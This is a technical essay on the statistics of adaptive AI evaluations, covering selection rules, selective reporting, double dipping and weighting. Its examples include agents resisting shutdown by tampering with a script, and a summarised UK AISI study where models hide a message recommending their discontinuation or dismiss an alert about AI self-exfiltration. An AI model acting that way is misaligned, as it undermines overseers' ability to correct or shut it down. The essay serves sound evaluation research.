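The selection rule can be left out of the analysis even if nobody could write it down. When an auditor model steers a conversation, it is hard to say why it sent one message rather than another. But if the auditor sees only its instructions and the transcript so far, the probability of each message it sends, given what it has seen, doesn't depend on the target's goal. These probabilities therefore cancel when we compare the likelihood of the transcript under different goals. The same is true when a researcher chooses a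 test on a hunch, if the hunch comes only from the record.

### Missing responses and the likelihood principle

The result goes back to a 1976 paper on missing data by the statistician Donald Rubin. Before that paper, according to *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018), researchers commonly assumed that gaps in their data arose completely at random. Rubin found a much weaker condition under which they could ignore the cause of the gaps. An adaptive test fits his framework if we imagine that the agent has a response to every scenario the tester could have run. The tester sees a few of these responses, and the rest are missing data.

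Rubin called this condition *missing at random*. It holds if, given the responses we have, this pattern of gaps would be equally probable whatever the missing responses were. An adaptive tester meets it easily, because the choice of tests can't depend on responses the tester hasn't seen. The name is misleading, since the halving search for an agent's price limit involves no randomness and still satisfies the condition. Rubin also required that the parameters of the process that produces the gaps be distinct from the quantity under study, so that knowing one gives no information about the other.

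These two requirements are enough for comparing likelihoods, but not for claims about how a result would vary over repeated tests. Van Rijn, Ali and colleagues (2023) explain in *Adjusted Residuals for Evaluating Conditional Independence in IRT Models* that such claims also require the pattern of missing responses to be unrelated to the observed responses, a requirement that an adaptive test breaks by design. An evaluator can therefore ignore the selection rule when calculating a likelihood ratio, but not when calculating a false-positive rate.

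In ordinary data, nobody can check whether values are missing at random, because the check would require the missing values. AI testers have an advantage over survey researchers when a program picks the scenarios, because they can check its logs to see whether it had access to anything besides the record.

The same conclusion follows from the more general *likelihood principle*, which holds that all the evidence an experiment gives about an unknown quantity lies in how probable each candidate value made the result that occurred. Two results therefore give the same evidence if their probabilities differ only by a factor that is the same for every candidate value. In the example, the adaptive products are 0.45 times the planned ones under both goals. Allan Birnbaum derived the principle in 1962 from two ideas that most statisticians accept. One is that if a coin toss decides which of two experiments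 to run, the experiment not run has no bearing on the evidence. Statisticians still dispute the derivation. The principle also covers only what the evidence is, not what to do about it, so a company deciding whether to release a model can reasonably care how often its testing procedure would clear a dangerous one.

### Runs that nobody reports

A tester runs the clarified scenario five times. The agent resists once and complies four times, and the tester publishes only the transcript with the resistance. What the transcript is worth depends on what readers know about the other runs:

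| What the reader knows | Probability under survival | Probability under task completion | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "One run, and the agent resisted" | 0.70 | 0.10 | 7 |
| "At least one of five runs ended in resistance" | 0.998 | 0.41 | 2.4 |
| "Exactly one of five runs ended in resistance" | 0.028 | 0.33 | 0.086 |

A reader who takes the transcript for the whole test will conclude that it favors the survival hypothesis over the task hypothesis by 7 to 1. A reader who knows that there were five runs, and that the tester would have shown any resistance that occurred, should lower that ratio to 2.4 to 1, because even a task agent resists at least once in five runs 41% of the time. With twenty runs, the ratio would be only 1.14 to 1. The full record, in which one of the five runs showed resistance, favors the task hypothesis by nearly 12 to 1.

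The choice of scenarios caused no problem here, since the tester ran the same one five times. The problem was the choice of what to publish, which depended on responses that the reader never sees. One condition for ignoring selection, given in *Coping with Selection Effects* (2019), a primer on data in which some cases never appear, is that the selection must not depend on unobserved data.

Kristensen and Parner describe a subtler version, in which an investigator runs a whole study, finds the point at which the running average was highest, and discards everything after it, as if the study had stopped there. If the agent resisted only in the first of the five runs, the investigator would report one run and one resistance. The published record would look the same as that of a tester who really did stop after one run, but a ratio of 7 is justified only for the honest tester.

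*Pseudo-marginal Sampling for Selective Inference* (2026) sets out statisticians' standard remedy for selective reporting, which is to analyze the reported data conditional on the criteria for reporting them. If the tester in the example shows only resistant transcripts, a published transcript is certain to be resistant under both goals, so the ratio is 1 and the transcript's content doesn't favor either goal. The ratio of 2.4 comes entirely from the tester having had something to publish.

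A reporting rule can also be harmless for one record and not for another. Suppose the tester publishes all five runs if any of them ended in resistance, and otherwise publishes nothing. Readers can take a published batch at face value, because its responses made publication certain under either goal, and one resistance in five still gives a likelihood ratio of 0.086. But if nothing is published, a reader who knows about the test has strong evidence for the task hypothesis, because five compliances are 243 times more probable under it. *On the definition of informative vs. ignorable nuisance process* (2019) likewise reads Rubin's definition as a condition on the pattern of gaps that actually occurred. Meeting that condition is enough for weighing the record in hand. Claims about how an analysis would perform over many repetitions require the condition to hold for every record that could have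 occurred, and *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (2013) urges researchers to make this distinction explicit.

Runs can also go missing without any intent to mislead. *Missing Responses and IRT Ability Estimation* (1996) examines exam questions that students skip or run out of time to answer, and whether an analysis can ignore each kind of gap. Agents leave similar gaps when they crash, refuse or stall, as Gemini did when it seemed to be accepting shutdown. If a survival agent stalls in 5% of runs and a task agent in 20%, each stalled run favors the task hypothesis by 4 to 1, and a tester who discards such runs as technical failures loses that evidence. It is safer to count a stall as a possible response.

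### Responses that depend on earlier tests

Test results may not be independent if the agent remembers earlier tests or the tester runs several in one conversation. Suppose the two clarified runs were in the same session, and the agent complied once and then repeated itself. The repeat was certain under either goal, so its ratio is 1 instead of 1/3, and the ratio for the whole record is 0.44 instead of 0.148. The error from assuming independence grows with the number of runs. Ten compliances in a row favor the task hypothesis by 59,000 to 1 if they are independent, but by only 3 to 1 if the last nine are copies of the first. In educational testing, van Rijn and colleagues likewise note that such dependence makes a measurement look more precise than it is.

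The selection terms still cancel in this case, because the tester's choices still depend only on the record. But the analysis can no longer use the same response probabilities as in a fixed suite. The response model has to give the probability of each response given the goal, the scenario and everything that came before. That is hard to estimate, so it is simpler to start every test in a fresh session with no memory of the others. This isn't possible in a conversation steered by an auditor, where it is safest to count the whole conversation as one test with one outcome, rather than each reply as separate evidence.

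Checking for such dependence is harder in adaptive data. On a three-question exam, for example, students who get A right might go on to C, while students who get it wrong go on to B. Everyone who answers B must have failed A, so the answers look related even if each depends only on the student's ability. *Does Adaptive Testing Violate Local Independence?* (Mislevy and Chang, 1998) found that adaptive testing only seems to break the assumption of independent responses, and that the apparent violation disappears once the notation includes how the test selected its questions. The usual statistical checks leave this out. Van Rijn and colleagues show that a standard check, which compares how often pairs of answers occur with how often they should, gives wrong results on adaptive exams unless researchers adjust it to the routing rules. A tester who applied the unadjusted check to an adaptive record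 might attribute to the agent a pattern that the selection rule produced.

### A tester who knows more than the record

Testers often know things about the target that are not in the record. For example, a developer may have read the training data and formed a suspicion about the target's goal. Suppose this leads the developer to choose the clarified scenario 90% of the time when the target is a survival agent and 50% of the time when it is a task agent. The choice itself is then evidence for survival, with a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. If the developer makes this choice once and the three responses are as before, the full likelihood ratio is 1.8 × 0.148, or about 0.27.

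An outside analyst who doesn't know what the developer knew can't calculate the 1.8. Leaving it out loses information, but the 0.148 still correctly measures the evidence from the responses. To see why, suppose the agent has the task goal. In the clarified scenario, the ratio for survival is 7 with probability 0.1 and 1/3 with probability 0.9, which averages exactly 1. In the ambiguous scenario, it is 4/3 with probability 0.6 and 1/2 with probability 0.4, which also averages 1. The same holds for any scenario, so a developer who picks among them, for whatever reason, cannot make the average favor the false hypothesis.

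Chipeta and Diggle (2015), in *Comment on Article by Ferreira and Gamerman*, make a related point about mapping. They were helping to plan a malaria survey around a national park in Malawi that would use earlier results to decide the order of household visits. They split the likelihood into a part for the choice of locations and a part for the measurements, and conclude that researchers can legitimately use the measurements alone, although this may be inefficient if the choices also carry information.

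The way tests were chosen can be left out of the analysis only if the tester's private knowledge concerns the goal and not the agent's quirks. Suppose one wording in ten confuses a task agent and always makes it resist, so it resists in 10% of clarified runs. A tester who has found that wording in unpublished drafts uses it in ten new runs, gets ten resistances and reports them all. The response model is right on average over all wordings, but here it gives a likelihood ratio of 7 to the tenth power, or more than 280 million to 1, in favor of the wrong hypothesis. Chipeta and Diggle call sampling *preferential* when the choice of locations depends on the hidden quantity the survey measures, and a choice of wordings can be preferential in the same sense.

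Rewriting scenarios until they produce misbehavior, as Järviniemi and colleagues did with their first drafts, carries this risk. Researchers who rerun the finished scenario and leave the drafts out of the analysis avoid reporting only the successes. The new runs are sound evidence if the finished wording brings out the goal, but not if it merely confuses the model. The abandoned drafts would help readers tell whether the model was pursuing the goal or was confused.

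Research on exams suggests that private knowledge does the most damage to goal attribution when researchers use the same adaptive tests both to build the response model and to judge the goal. Jewsbury, Lu and van Rijn, in *A General Framework for Modeling Missing Data Due to Item Selection*, distinguish internal selection, which uses a student's earlier answers, from external selection, which uses something else, such as education level. Glas (2006), in *Violations of ignorability in computerized adaptive testing*, studied tests that choose questions using outside information about the student, or that let students go back and change answers. Both practices violate Rubin's condition. The violation caused no gross bias in the estimates of ability when Glas already knew the properties of the questions, but it did cause bias when he had to estimate those properties from the same data.

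### Hypotheses written after the data

After reading the transcripts, someone may propose that the agent resists once to see whether anyone reacts and then complies for as long as it thinks people are watching. Under this hypothesis, the record of one resistance and two compliances has a probability of 1, compared with 0.486 under the task hypothesis and 0.072 under the survival hypothesis. The new hypothesis therefore fits the record best, but the comparison is biased toward any hypothesis written to fit the data.

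The correction should be made in the prior odds. Three yes-or-no responses can form eight patterns, and for each one someone could have written a story that predicts it exactly. Before the test, there was no reason to prefer this story to the other seven. If the eight stories share their prior probability equally, the observed responses had an average probability of 1/8 under the family, and they favor the task hypothesis over the family by about 4 to 1. A story with independent support should get more than an equal share. For example, the idea that Gemini took the shutdown notice for part of the puzzle came from reading its transcripts, but people do set such puzzles, and models have plenty of reason to expect them. The quickest way to settle the matter is to test a new scenario for which the hypotheses predict different responses, since the new response did not influence any of them.

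Statisticians have long disagreed about whether Bayesian reasoning needs further correction for choices made after seeing the data. *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020) describes two camps. One adjusts the analysis because selection favors some data over others. The other, the traditional Bayesian view, holds that what might have happened is irrelevant once the data have been observed. Philip Dawid gave the best-known statement of this view in 1994, arguing that a posterior distribution is the same whether researchers chose the quantity it describes before or after seeing the data.

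*Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) uses an example by Stephen Senn to show how leaving selection out of the analysis can be reasonable. Researchers test many drugs and report on the one with the best average result. Luck will have helped the winner, so its average overstates its effect. But if the true effects are independent draws from a bell curve centered on zero with variance 1, and the measurement error has variance 4, the Bayesian estimate for any drug is one fifth of its measured average, so a measured effect of 5 becomes an estimate of 1. This estimate already accounts for the winner's luck and needs no further adjustment for how the drug was chosen.

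Selection does have to be included in the analysis when the quantities are linked. The same paper reports a distinction by Micha Mandel and Yosef Rinott that also applies to AI testing. Suppose a tester runs batches of five clarified runs until some batch contains a resistance, then publishes that batch and hides the others. The published batch has one resistance. If every batch came from a different model with its own unrelated goal, the hidden batches give no information about the published model, and the ratio is 0.086 as before. If every batch came from the same model, the hidden batches are evidence about it too. They contained only compliance, and there were probably more of them if the task hypothesis is true, so including them lowers the ratio to 0.035, or 28 to 1 for the task hypothesis. Successive versions of one model fall somewhere in between, since their goals are probably similar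 but not identical.

### When the prior links the goal to the design

Kristensen and Parner's main argument is that a Bayesian analysis can depend on the design even if the tester followed the rules perfectly. They imagine two investigators measuring the effect of a treatment. Investigator A always takes ten measurements, while Investigator B stops after five if the average exceeds 1 and otherwise takes all ten. In the simulated data, the first five average 0.77, so B continues, and both get the same ten numbers, which average 0.88. If they use the same prior for the effect, both estimate it at 0.89.

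Kristensen and Parner then consider whether B chose a threshold of 1 because people who design trials know something about the treatment and set higher thresholds for stronger ones. To model this, they use a prior in which the threshold equals the true effect minus 0.5, with a little random variation. Under this prior, B's decision to continue suggests a high threshold, which suggests a strong effect. B's estimate rises to 1.62, closer to the simulation's true effect of 2, while A's stays at 0.89.

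This shows that cancellation depends on the prior as well as the procedure, as Rubin's requirement that the settings be distinct from the quantity under study already implied. But B's estimate averages over all the thresholds B might have used. An analyst who knows that the threshold was 1 can put that into the prior directly. The decision to continue then follows from the threshold and the first five numbers, so it drops out of the analysis again. On Kristensen and Parner's assumptions, this analyst would estimate the effect at about 1.5, almost entirely because of the assumed link between effect and threshold. If a lab publishes its stopping threshold and its reasons for choosing it, readers don't have to guess them, but they still have to decide whether the threshold is a clue to what the lab expected its model to do.

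Linero's *In Nonparametric and High-Dimensional Models, Bayesian Ignorability is an Informative Prior* (2021) raises a harder problem for models with many unknowns. It considers analyses with many background features, some of which affect the outcome and some of which affect which cases researchers observe. Selection bias arises when the same features do both. To ignore the selection process, the analyst has to treat the two sets of effects as independent in the prior. Because two independent random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, the analyst has in effect assumed that there is almost no selection bias. With 100 features, the chance that the two sets of effects have a correlation beyond 0.3 in either direction is well under 1%. Linero proves that when the number of features grows as fast as the number of observations, the data do not correct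 this assumption, and the estimates can be heavily biased.

Scenarios for language models have many features, such as the wording, the stakes, who gives the instruction and how realistic the setting looks. Testers tend to pick the features they expect to cause misbehavior, so the features that affect selection are likely to be the ones that affect the response. This overlap matters when researchers use the tests themselves to estimate how dozens of features influence the response. It doesn't affect a comparison like the one above, where the response model uses fixed numbers from another source. Linero's remedy is to estimate each case's probability of selection and include it in the model of the outcome. In an adaptive test, the program could record this probability for every scenario it picks, so researchers wouldn't need to estimate it.

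### A wrong response model

All of these calculations assume that one of the hypotheses is true and that its response probabilities are right. Suppose instead that the agent has neither goal. Whatever its instructions, it mistakes the shutdown notice for part of the puzzle half the time and tampers with the script, so it resists in five of every ten runs of either scenario. After ten ambiguous runs, the likelihood ratio is 7.6 to 1 for the task hypothesis. After ten clarified runs, it is 69 to 1 for the survival hypothesis. The selection terms cancel in both cases, but which hypothesis is favored depends on the scenario the tester chose. An adaptive rule that selects the scenario where the two hypotheses differ most would keep choosing the clarified one, and the tester would become increasingly confident that the agent has a survival goal.

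Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in general in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*. They open with the example of a curve, *y* = *x*². If researchers fit a curve of the right shape, it matters little where along the *x* axis they measure. If they fit a straight line, measurements from one part of the axis produce a line that predicts badly elsewhere, and adaptive methods tend to concentrate measurements in this way. In their simulations, the bias was worse when the model was further from the truth. A model that was more flexible than necessary did not cause this bias, and a model that allowed for more random variation in the responses was less biased. They found the same pattern in a simulated experiment on people's preferences.

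The bias comes from which tests the tester runs, not from choosing them in response to earlier answers. In the straight-line problems that Sloman and colleagues analyzed, the best sequence of measurements doesn't depend on the results, so researchers could write it down in advance and get the same bias. A fixed suite of only clarified scenarios would likewise lead a tester to wrongly attribute the puzzle-solver's behavior to a survival goal.

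Allowing for more random variation helps in the shutdown example too. If the response model gave resistance in the clarified scenario a probability of 0.6 under a survival goal and 0.3 under a task-completion goal, the ten clarified runs would favor survival by about 2 to 1 instead of 69 to 1. But agents that do have a survival goal would take longer to identify.

Adding the missing hypothesis helps more, but only if the tests can separate it from the others. Suppose the list includes a puzzle hypothesis that predicts resistance half the time in both scenarios. The ten clarified runs favor it over survival by only 2.4 to 1, because survival predicts a fairly similar rate in that scenario. Ten runs of each scenario favor it by 22 to 1 over survival and by about 200 to 1 over task completion. Most of the evidence against survival comes from the ambiguous scenario, which does little to separate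 survival from task completion. An adaptive rule that compares only those two hypotheses therefore gives no reason to run it.

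## Error rates and estimates after adaptive testing

In an ignorable design, a likelihood ratio depends only on the responses in the record, but an error rate also depends on other records that the tester might have produced. A false-positive rate of 5% means that if the tester repeated the whole procedure on many agents without the goal, the tester would wrongly conclude that the agent had it in 5% of the repetitions. To calculate that rate, we need to know which tests the tester would have run if the agent had responded differently.

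In the clarified scenario, each resistance multiplies the likelihood ratio for survival by 7 and each compliance divides it by 3. Suppose two testers agree to report a survival goal if the ratio reaches 5. One runs ten tests and then calculates the ratio. The other calculates it after every test and stops as soon as it reaches 5, or after ten tests. If the agent has the task goal, and so resists only 10% of the time, the first tester wrongly reports a survival goal 0.16% of the time and the second does so 13% of the time, mostly because a single resistance on the first test is enough to stop. The ratio of 7 from that test still correctly measures its evidence, but checking after every test produces misleading ratios far more often. In clinical trials, Klim McPherson showed in 1974 that testing accumulating data ten times at a 5% threshold raises the false-positive rate to nearly 20%, according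 to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article*.

### Analyzing a fixed suite

A fixed suite avoids these complications because the tester runs the same tests whatever the agent does. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 of 200 scenarios, each run once. The observed rate is 10%, with a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 200), or 2.1 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 14%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends treating an evaluation's questions as a sample from a larger, unseen pool. The interval then describes the model's rate on the whole pool, provided the scenarios are a fair sample of it.

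Comparing two models is also simple, because both faced the same scenarios. Suppose a second model misbehaves in 11 of the 200, including 8 where the first model did too. The two models then differ in 15 scenarios, 12 where only the first misbehaved and 3 where only the second did. If the models were equally prone to misbehave, each of the 15 would be a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur 3.5% of the time. An analysis that ignored the pairing would give about 9%, because it would count differences in difficulty between scenarios as noise.

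### Averages from adaptive tests

In an adaptive test, even the average response to a single scenario can be biased. Suppose two wordings of a scenario each make an agent misbehave half the time. A tester runs each wording once, then gives a third run to the one that produced misbehavior, tossing a coin if they tied. Over many repetitions, the observed rate for each wording averages 44%. This happens because a wording that produces misbehavior on its first run tends to get another run, which on average pulls its rate back toward the true 50%, while a wording that produces none tends to stay at zero.

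Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that averages from adaptively collected data come out too low under fairly natural conditions on the selection rule. Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, simulated a mild case with two identical options. The experiment split the first half of the runs evenly and gave 90% of the second half to whichever option was ahead. The plain average for each option was still too low.

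The bias can also exaggerate a difference between conditions. *10 Things to Know About Adaptive Experimental Design*, a guide from EGAP, a network of social scientists who run field experiments, reports a simulation with a control group and eight treatments. The true success rate was 10% for the control group and 20% for the best treatment. The experiment assigned more people to whichever option looked best and stopped once one was 95% likely to be the best. Over 1,000 repetitions, the estimated rate averaged 20.2% for the best treatment but only 8.3% for the control group, so the estimated effect was 11.9 percentage points instead of 10. An auditor who mostly runs the scenarios that produce misbehavior, and only occasionally runs the harmless control version, would exaggerate the effect of a threat in the same way.

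### Picking the scenario with the highest rate

Adaptive testers often report on the scenario that produced the most misbehavior, which leads to the opposite error, an overestimate. Suppose researchers write twenty scenarios in which a company plans to replace an AI model, and run each one ten times. The model's true misbehavior rate is 10% in every scenario. By chance, some scenarios will show no misbehavior and others two or three cases, and the highest observed rate will average about 30%. If the researchers run that scenario again, its rate will return to about 10% on average, an effect called regression to the mean.

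Suppose the researchers remove the threat of replacement before the rerun, and the rate falls from 30% to 10%. It would have fallen just as far with the threat still there, so the drop is not evidence that the model had been misbehaving to protect itself.

The problem shrinks with more runs per scenario and grows with more scenarios. With 100 runs per scenario, the highest rate averages about 16%. With 200 scenarios of ten runs each, it averages 42%.

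Statisticians call this mistake *circular analysis*, or double dipping. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes it as using the same data first to define what to test and then to test it. Its example is a study in which a treatment has no average effect on nerve cells. The researchers then divide the cells by how active they were before treatment, and this division makes the treatment seem to excite the quiet cells and calm the active ones.

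Using data twice isn't always wrong, though. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* quotes a definition by Kriegeskorte and colleagues, under which double dipping spoils a test only if the selection criterion and the test result are related when there is no real effect. Suppose the threat has no effect, and researchers run each of the twenty scenarios five times with it and five times without it. If they choose the scenario with the most misbehavior across all ten runs, they will overestimate its misbehavior rate as about 30%, but equally with and without the threat, so no false effect appears. If they choose using only the five threat runs, a false effect appears, because the chosen scenario will show misbehavior in about 40% of runs with the threat and 10% without it.

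### The Propensity Inference study

Järviniemi and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute faced this problem when they studied why models act against people's wishes, because they revised their scenarios until some misbehavior appeared. They warn that a researcher who revises a threatening scenario until the model misbehaves, and then removes the threat, should expect the rate of misbehavior to fall for no interesting reason. They preregistered their study, publishing their questions and planned analysis in advance, and took several precautions against circular analysis.

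The study covers 628,653 runs of 23 language models from four companies across 11 test environments. In each environment, the model has an opportunity to do something that the people in the scenario would not want. In one, an AI that sorts a chief executive's messages can hide a message that recommends discontinuing it. In another, a security assistant can dismiss an alert about an AI copying itself out of the company's computers. A language model judged each run using a description of the specific behavior to look for.

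The researchers varied 12 features of these environments, which they call factors. Six are strategic, meaning that they change what a goal-directed system would gain or risk by misbehaving:

- whether the model has a stated goal
- whether people in the scenario have a conflicting goal
- whether the model is under threat
- whether anyone will review its actions
- whether the misbehavior would achieve anything
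- whether its reasoning is private

The non-strategic factors are instructions to avoid misaligned behavior, to act independently and to reason in a certain way, plus the amount of irrelevant material, the date, and the label on the model's reasoning section. In every run, a program set each factor at random, independently of the others. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each factor multiplies the odds of misbehavior. They prefer odds to percentage points because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger change in behavior than a rise from 50% to 54%.

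Their main precaution was to test each revision of an environment on randomly drawn combinations of factors, not just on the combination most likely to cause misbehavior. This works like choosing a scenario by its total over runs with and without the threat. They also tested revisions on randomly chosen models to avoid tuning the environments to one model.

Some risk remained because the random draws were uneven. The program included a goal conflict in 75% of runs and a threat of replacement in 50%, to produce more misbehavior to study. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that this gave them stronger feedback on how revisions affected the common combinations. For example, suppose each wording has a misbehavior rate of either 0% or 20% with a goal conflict and, independently, either 0% or 20% without one, depending on quirks of the text. On average, the conflict has no effect. A researcher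 who draws conflict runs 75% of the time and keeps the half of the wordings with the most misbehavior will keep exactly those with a 20% rate under conflict. Without the conflict, the same wordings average 10%, so the conflict seems to double the rate. Rerunning the chosen wordings would give the same result, because they really do have these rates. Järviniemi and colleagues think their procedure was fair enough that this is not a major limitation, but they don't estimate the size of the bias.

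Järviniemi and colleagues' main finding is that strategic and non-strategic factors explain the models' behavior about equally well. They compared how well the regression predicted behavior with the strategic factors alone, the non-strategic factors alone, both or neither. If strategic factors alone improved the fit by 60 units, non-strategic factors alone by 50 and both together by 100, the share credited to strategic factors would be (60 − 50 + 100) / 200, or 55%. For most models, this share was between 30% and 70%. The result excludes six of the 23 models because their data were inconclusive. The share showed no clear trend as models became more capable.

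The 50% figure means little, because a different list of factors could have given a different split, as UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* acknowledges. The effects of individual factors are more informative. Goal instructions and goal conflicts each raised the odds of misbehavior by a factor of about 1.5. When either had a clear effect on a model in an environment, the effect was in the expected direction 92% of the time. Threats had less consistent effects, and it made little difference whether the misbehavior would achieve anything. Järviniemi and colleagues interpret the latter result as some evidence that consequences don't strongly drive the behavior, though they may have made this factor too subtle for the models to notice.

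The goal-conflict result also depends heavily on one environment, in which a user asks the model to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. Recent Claude models often asked the user for confirmation first, which counted as misbehavior. When the researchers excluded this environment and three others where the model might have had good intentions, the more capable half of the models showed much smaller effects of goal instructions and goal conflicts, and a lower strategic share. Even the misbehavior rates can mislead, since all 678 cases for GPT-5 came from one environment, in which it failed to flag a wrong automated decision. Järviniemi and colleagues say that confusion explains some of these cases.

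The published study departs from its preregistered plan in a few places. Preregistration lets readers see these changes, and the appendix lists them. The researchers dropped three models because of their cost, changed the baseline for measuring how much the factors explain, and fitted one regression where they had planned two. They report that the changes to the analysis made little or no difference.

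### Collecting fresh data

The simplest remedy for circular analysis is a *confirmatory run*, in which researchers repeat the chosen tests and analyze only the new data. In the twenty-scenario example, they would rerun the chosen scenario with and without the threat. Both versions would show misbehavior in about 10% of runs, and the apparent effect would disappear. Researchers can analyze the new data as simply as data from a fixed suite, even if nobody can say how the scenario was chosen.

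The 200 exploratory runs don't count toward the final estimate, so researchers need about 140 fresh runs of each version to measure a 10% rate to within 5 percentage points. Fresh runs also can't remove the effects of a particular wording, as the goal-conflict example shows. For that, researchers need to write new wordings without looking at how the model responds to them.

Researchers could have tried a test on a released language model before preregistering it, and readers would have no sure way to tell. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest preregistering the experiment and then running it on the first eligible model released afterward. They tried this on two tasks where they knew the right answer. In one, models had to say which of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated. The correct number was presumably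 zero, since the reviews predate public chatbots. In the other, models judged which of two days' food logs had fewer calories, and the correct answer should have been the second day half the time.

Thomas and colleagues looked for prompts and settings that pushed a model toward a false result, then checked whether they did the same on the next model. Across 20 models and 11 configurations, the false result failed to carry over in 73.9% of cases on the first task and 72.7% on the second. In their own preregistered experiment, 6 of the 7 configurations that had worked on the previous model failed on the next one, Grok 4.20.

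Some of these failures may be regression to the mean. On the food task, a configuration counted as producing a false result if the model chose the second day at least 53% of the time. A model guessing at random on 100 pairs would reach that threshold 31% of the time, and would often fall below it on a second attempt. Testing a new model can show whether a scenario separates two goals in general, but it can't confirm that an older model has a particular goal.

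### Simulating the whole procedure

Researchers who want to keep their exploratory data can calculate the error rate of the entire procedure, including the selection. A program can use the response model to simulate an agent with a given goal. It draws a random response from the model, uses the selection rule to choose the next scenario, and repeats these steps until the test stops. After thousands of simulated tests, the researchers know how often the procedure would attribute the wrong goal. The 13% error rate for the tester who keeps checking is the same kind of figure, but that example is short enough to calculate exactly.

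The program would simulate a model that misbehaves 10% of the time in each of the twenty scenarios and record the highest count from each simulation. The table compares these counts with the counts for one scenario that the researchers chose in advance.

| Misbehaviors in ten runs | Chance for one scenario chosen in advance | Chance for the highest of twenty |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 7% | 77% |
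| 4 or more | 1.3% | 23% |
| 5 or more | 0.16% | 3.2% |

To keep the false-positive rate below 5%, the researchers need at least four misbehaviors in the scenario they chose in advance, but at least five in whichever of twenty scenarios had the most. The stricter threshold makes real effects harder to detect. A scenario with a true rate of 30% produces four or more misbehaviors 35% of the time, but five or more only 15% of the time.

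Simulation is harder when the researchers don't know all the probabilities. Cho, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference for Adaptive Experiments*, study experiments that compare several options, where the goal is to test a claim about one of them. The claim specifies that option's average, but the simulation also needs the averages of the others. Cho and colleagues show that plugging in the experiment's estimates of those averages fails to control the error rate, even when an experiment tries two options equally often and then gives all remaining runs to the one that did better. If the two options have the same true average, small errors in the estimates change how often each one gets the remaining runs in the simulation, so the simulated experiments no longer behave like the real one.

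A method called simulation with optimism simulates the experiment while deliberately overestimating the options other than the one under study. An experiment that favors promising options then gives the option under study fewer simulated trials, so the simulation allows for more chance variation in its average. In tests, the method gave confidence intervals up to 50% narrower than those of existing methods while still covering the true value as often as they should. The guarantee holds only in large experiments, and researchers must know the rule used to select options.

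If a researcher picks scenarios by hunch, no program can repeat the selection. A weaker guarantee is still available because, as long as the response model is right, the likelihood ratio for a false hypothesis averages 1 however the tester picks scenarios. The ratio can therefore reach 5 in at most one fifth of tests, since if it did so more often, a tester who always stopped at that moment would get an average above 1. Requiring a ratio of 20 keeps the error rate at or below 5%.

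Statisticians call such guarantees *anytime-valid*. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to benchmark scores, using a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that remains valid whenever the evaluator stops. An ordinary confidence interval can fail if the results determine when to stop. Anytime-valid methods again reduce precision. For the tester who keeps checking, the guaranteed limit on the error rate is 20%, while the actual rate is 13%. Cho and colleagues consider these methods underpowered in many uses because they protect against every possible selection rule, not just the one the experimenter used.

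### Choosing scenarios at random with known probabilities

A third approach is to make the selection rule partly random and record the probability of each choice. Suppose a model misbehaves 60% of the time in scenario A and 10% of the time in scenario B, and an adaptive program has come to choose A 80% of the time. The raw misbehavior rate over all runs will average 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.50. This figure depends on the program's choices as much as on the model's behavior. If the researchers want the average rate over the two scenarios, weighted equally, the correct figure is 0.35.

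*Inverse-probability weighting* recovers that answer by weighting each run by its scenario's intended share divided by the probability of choosing that scenario. Each scenario should count for half, so a run of A gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, and a run of B gets 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. On average, the weighted mean is 0.8 × 0.625 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 0.1 = 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35.

The method also works when the probabilities change with each response. Whatever has happened so far, a scenario with probability *p* contributes its response divided by *p* if the program chooses it and nothing otherwise, so its average contribution equals its response. Hadad and colleagues point out that the total must be divided by a fixed number, the planned number of runs. The plain average for one scenario divides by the number of runs that scenario got. That number depends on earlier responses, which causes the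 bias in the two-wordings example. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments*, prove that the weighted estimate is right on average even if the subjects change during the experiment. This would help if a developer updated a model partway through a long test, although the estimate would then describe the average over the whole period.

Weighting reduces precision more when the smallest selection probability is lower. With 100 runs split equally between A and B in advance, the average rate has a standard error of 4.1 percentage points. With random selection and weighting, the standard error is 4.4 points if the program selects A 80% of the time, 7.3 points at 95%, and 16 points at 99%. At 99%, the researchers would need about fifteen times as many runs to match the precision of the fixed split.

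The estimate is also erratic at such extremes. When the program chooses B only 1% of the time, 37% of experiments with 100 runs will not include B, and the weighted mean will then average 0.30. But if the program runs B once and the model misbehaves, that single run adds 0.50 to the estimate. These errors cancel over many experiments, but a researcher usually has only one. Marschner (2021), in *A General Framework for the Analysis of Adaptive Experiments*, warns of this kind of problem, where an analysis that is correct on average over all possible designs is biased for the design that occurred. He suggests checking whether the evidence from the choice of tests agrees with the evidence from the responses and, if they disagree, considering an analysis that takes the design as given.

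Statisticians have found ways to reduce the variance of these estimates. Hadad and colleagues fill in a predicted response for each scenario that the program didn't choose, and give less influence to runs from periods when a scenario was unlikely. This makes the estimate steady enough for ordinary confidence intervals in large experiments, but adds a small bias. Zhang and van der Laan (2025), in *Efficient Statistical Estimation for Sequential Adaptive Experiments with Implications for Adaptive Designs*, divide by a scenario's average probability over the whole experiment. Suppose the program chose B with a probability of 1% in the first half and 39% in the second, an average of 20%. A run of B from the first half would have a weight of 50 under the usual method but only 2.5 under theirs. This reduced the variance in their simulations, but the method requires the average probabilities to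 stabilize as the experiment grows.

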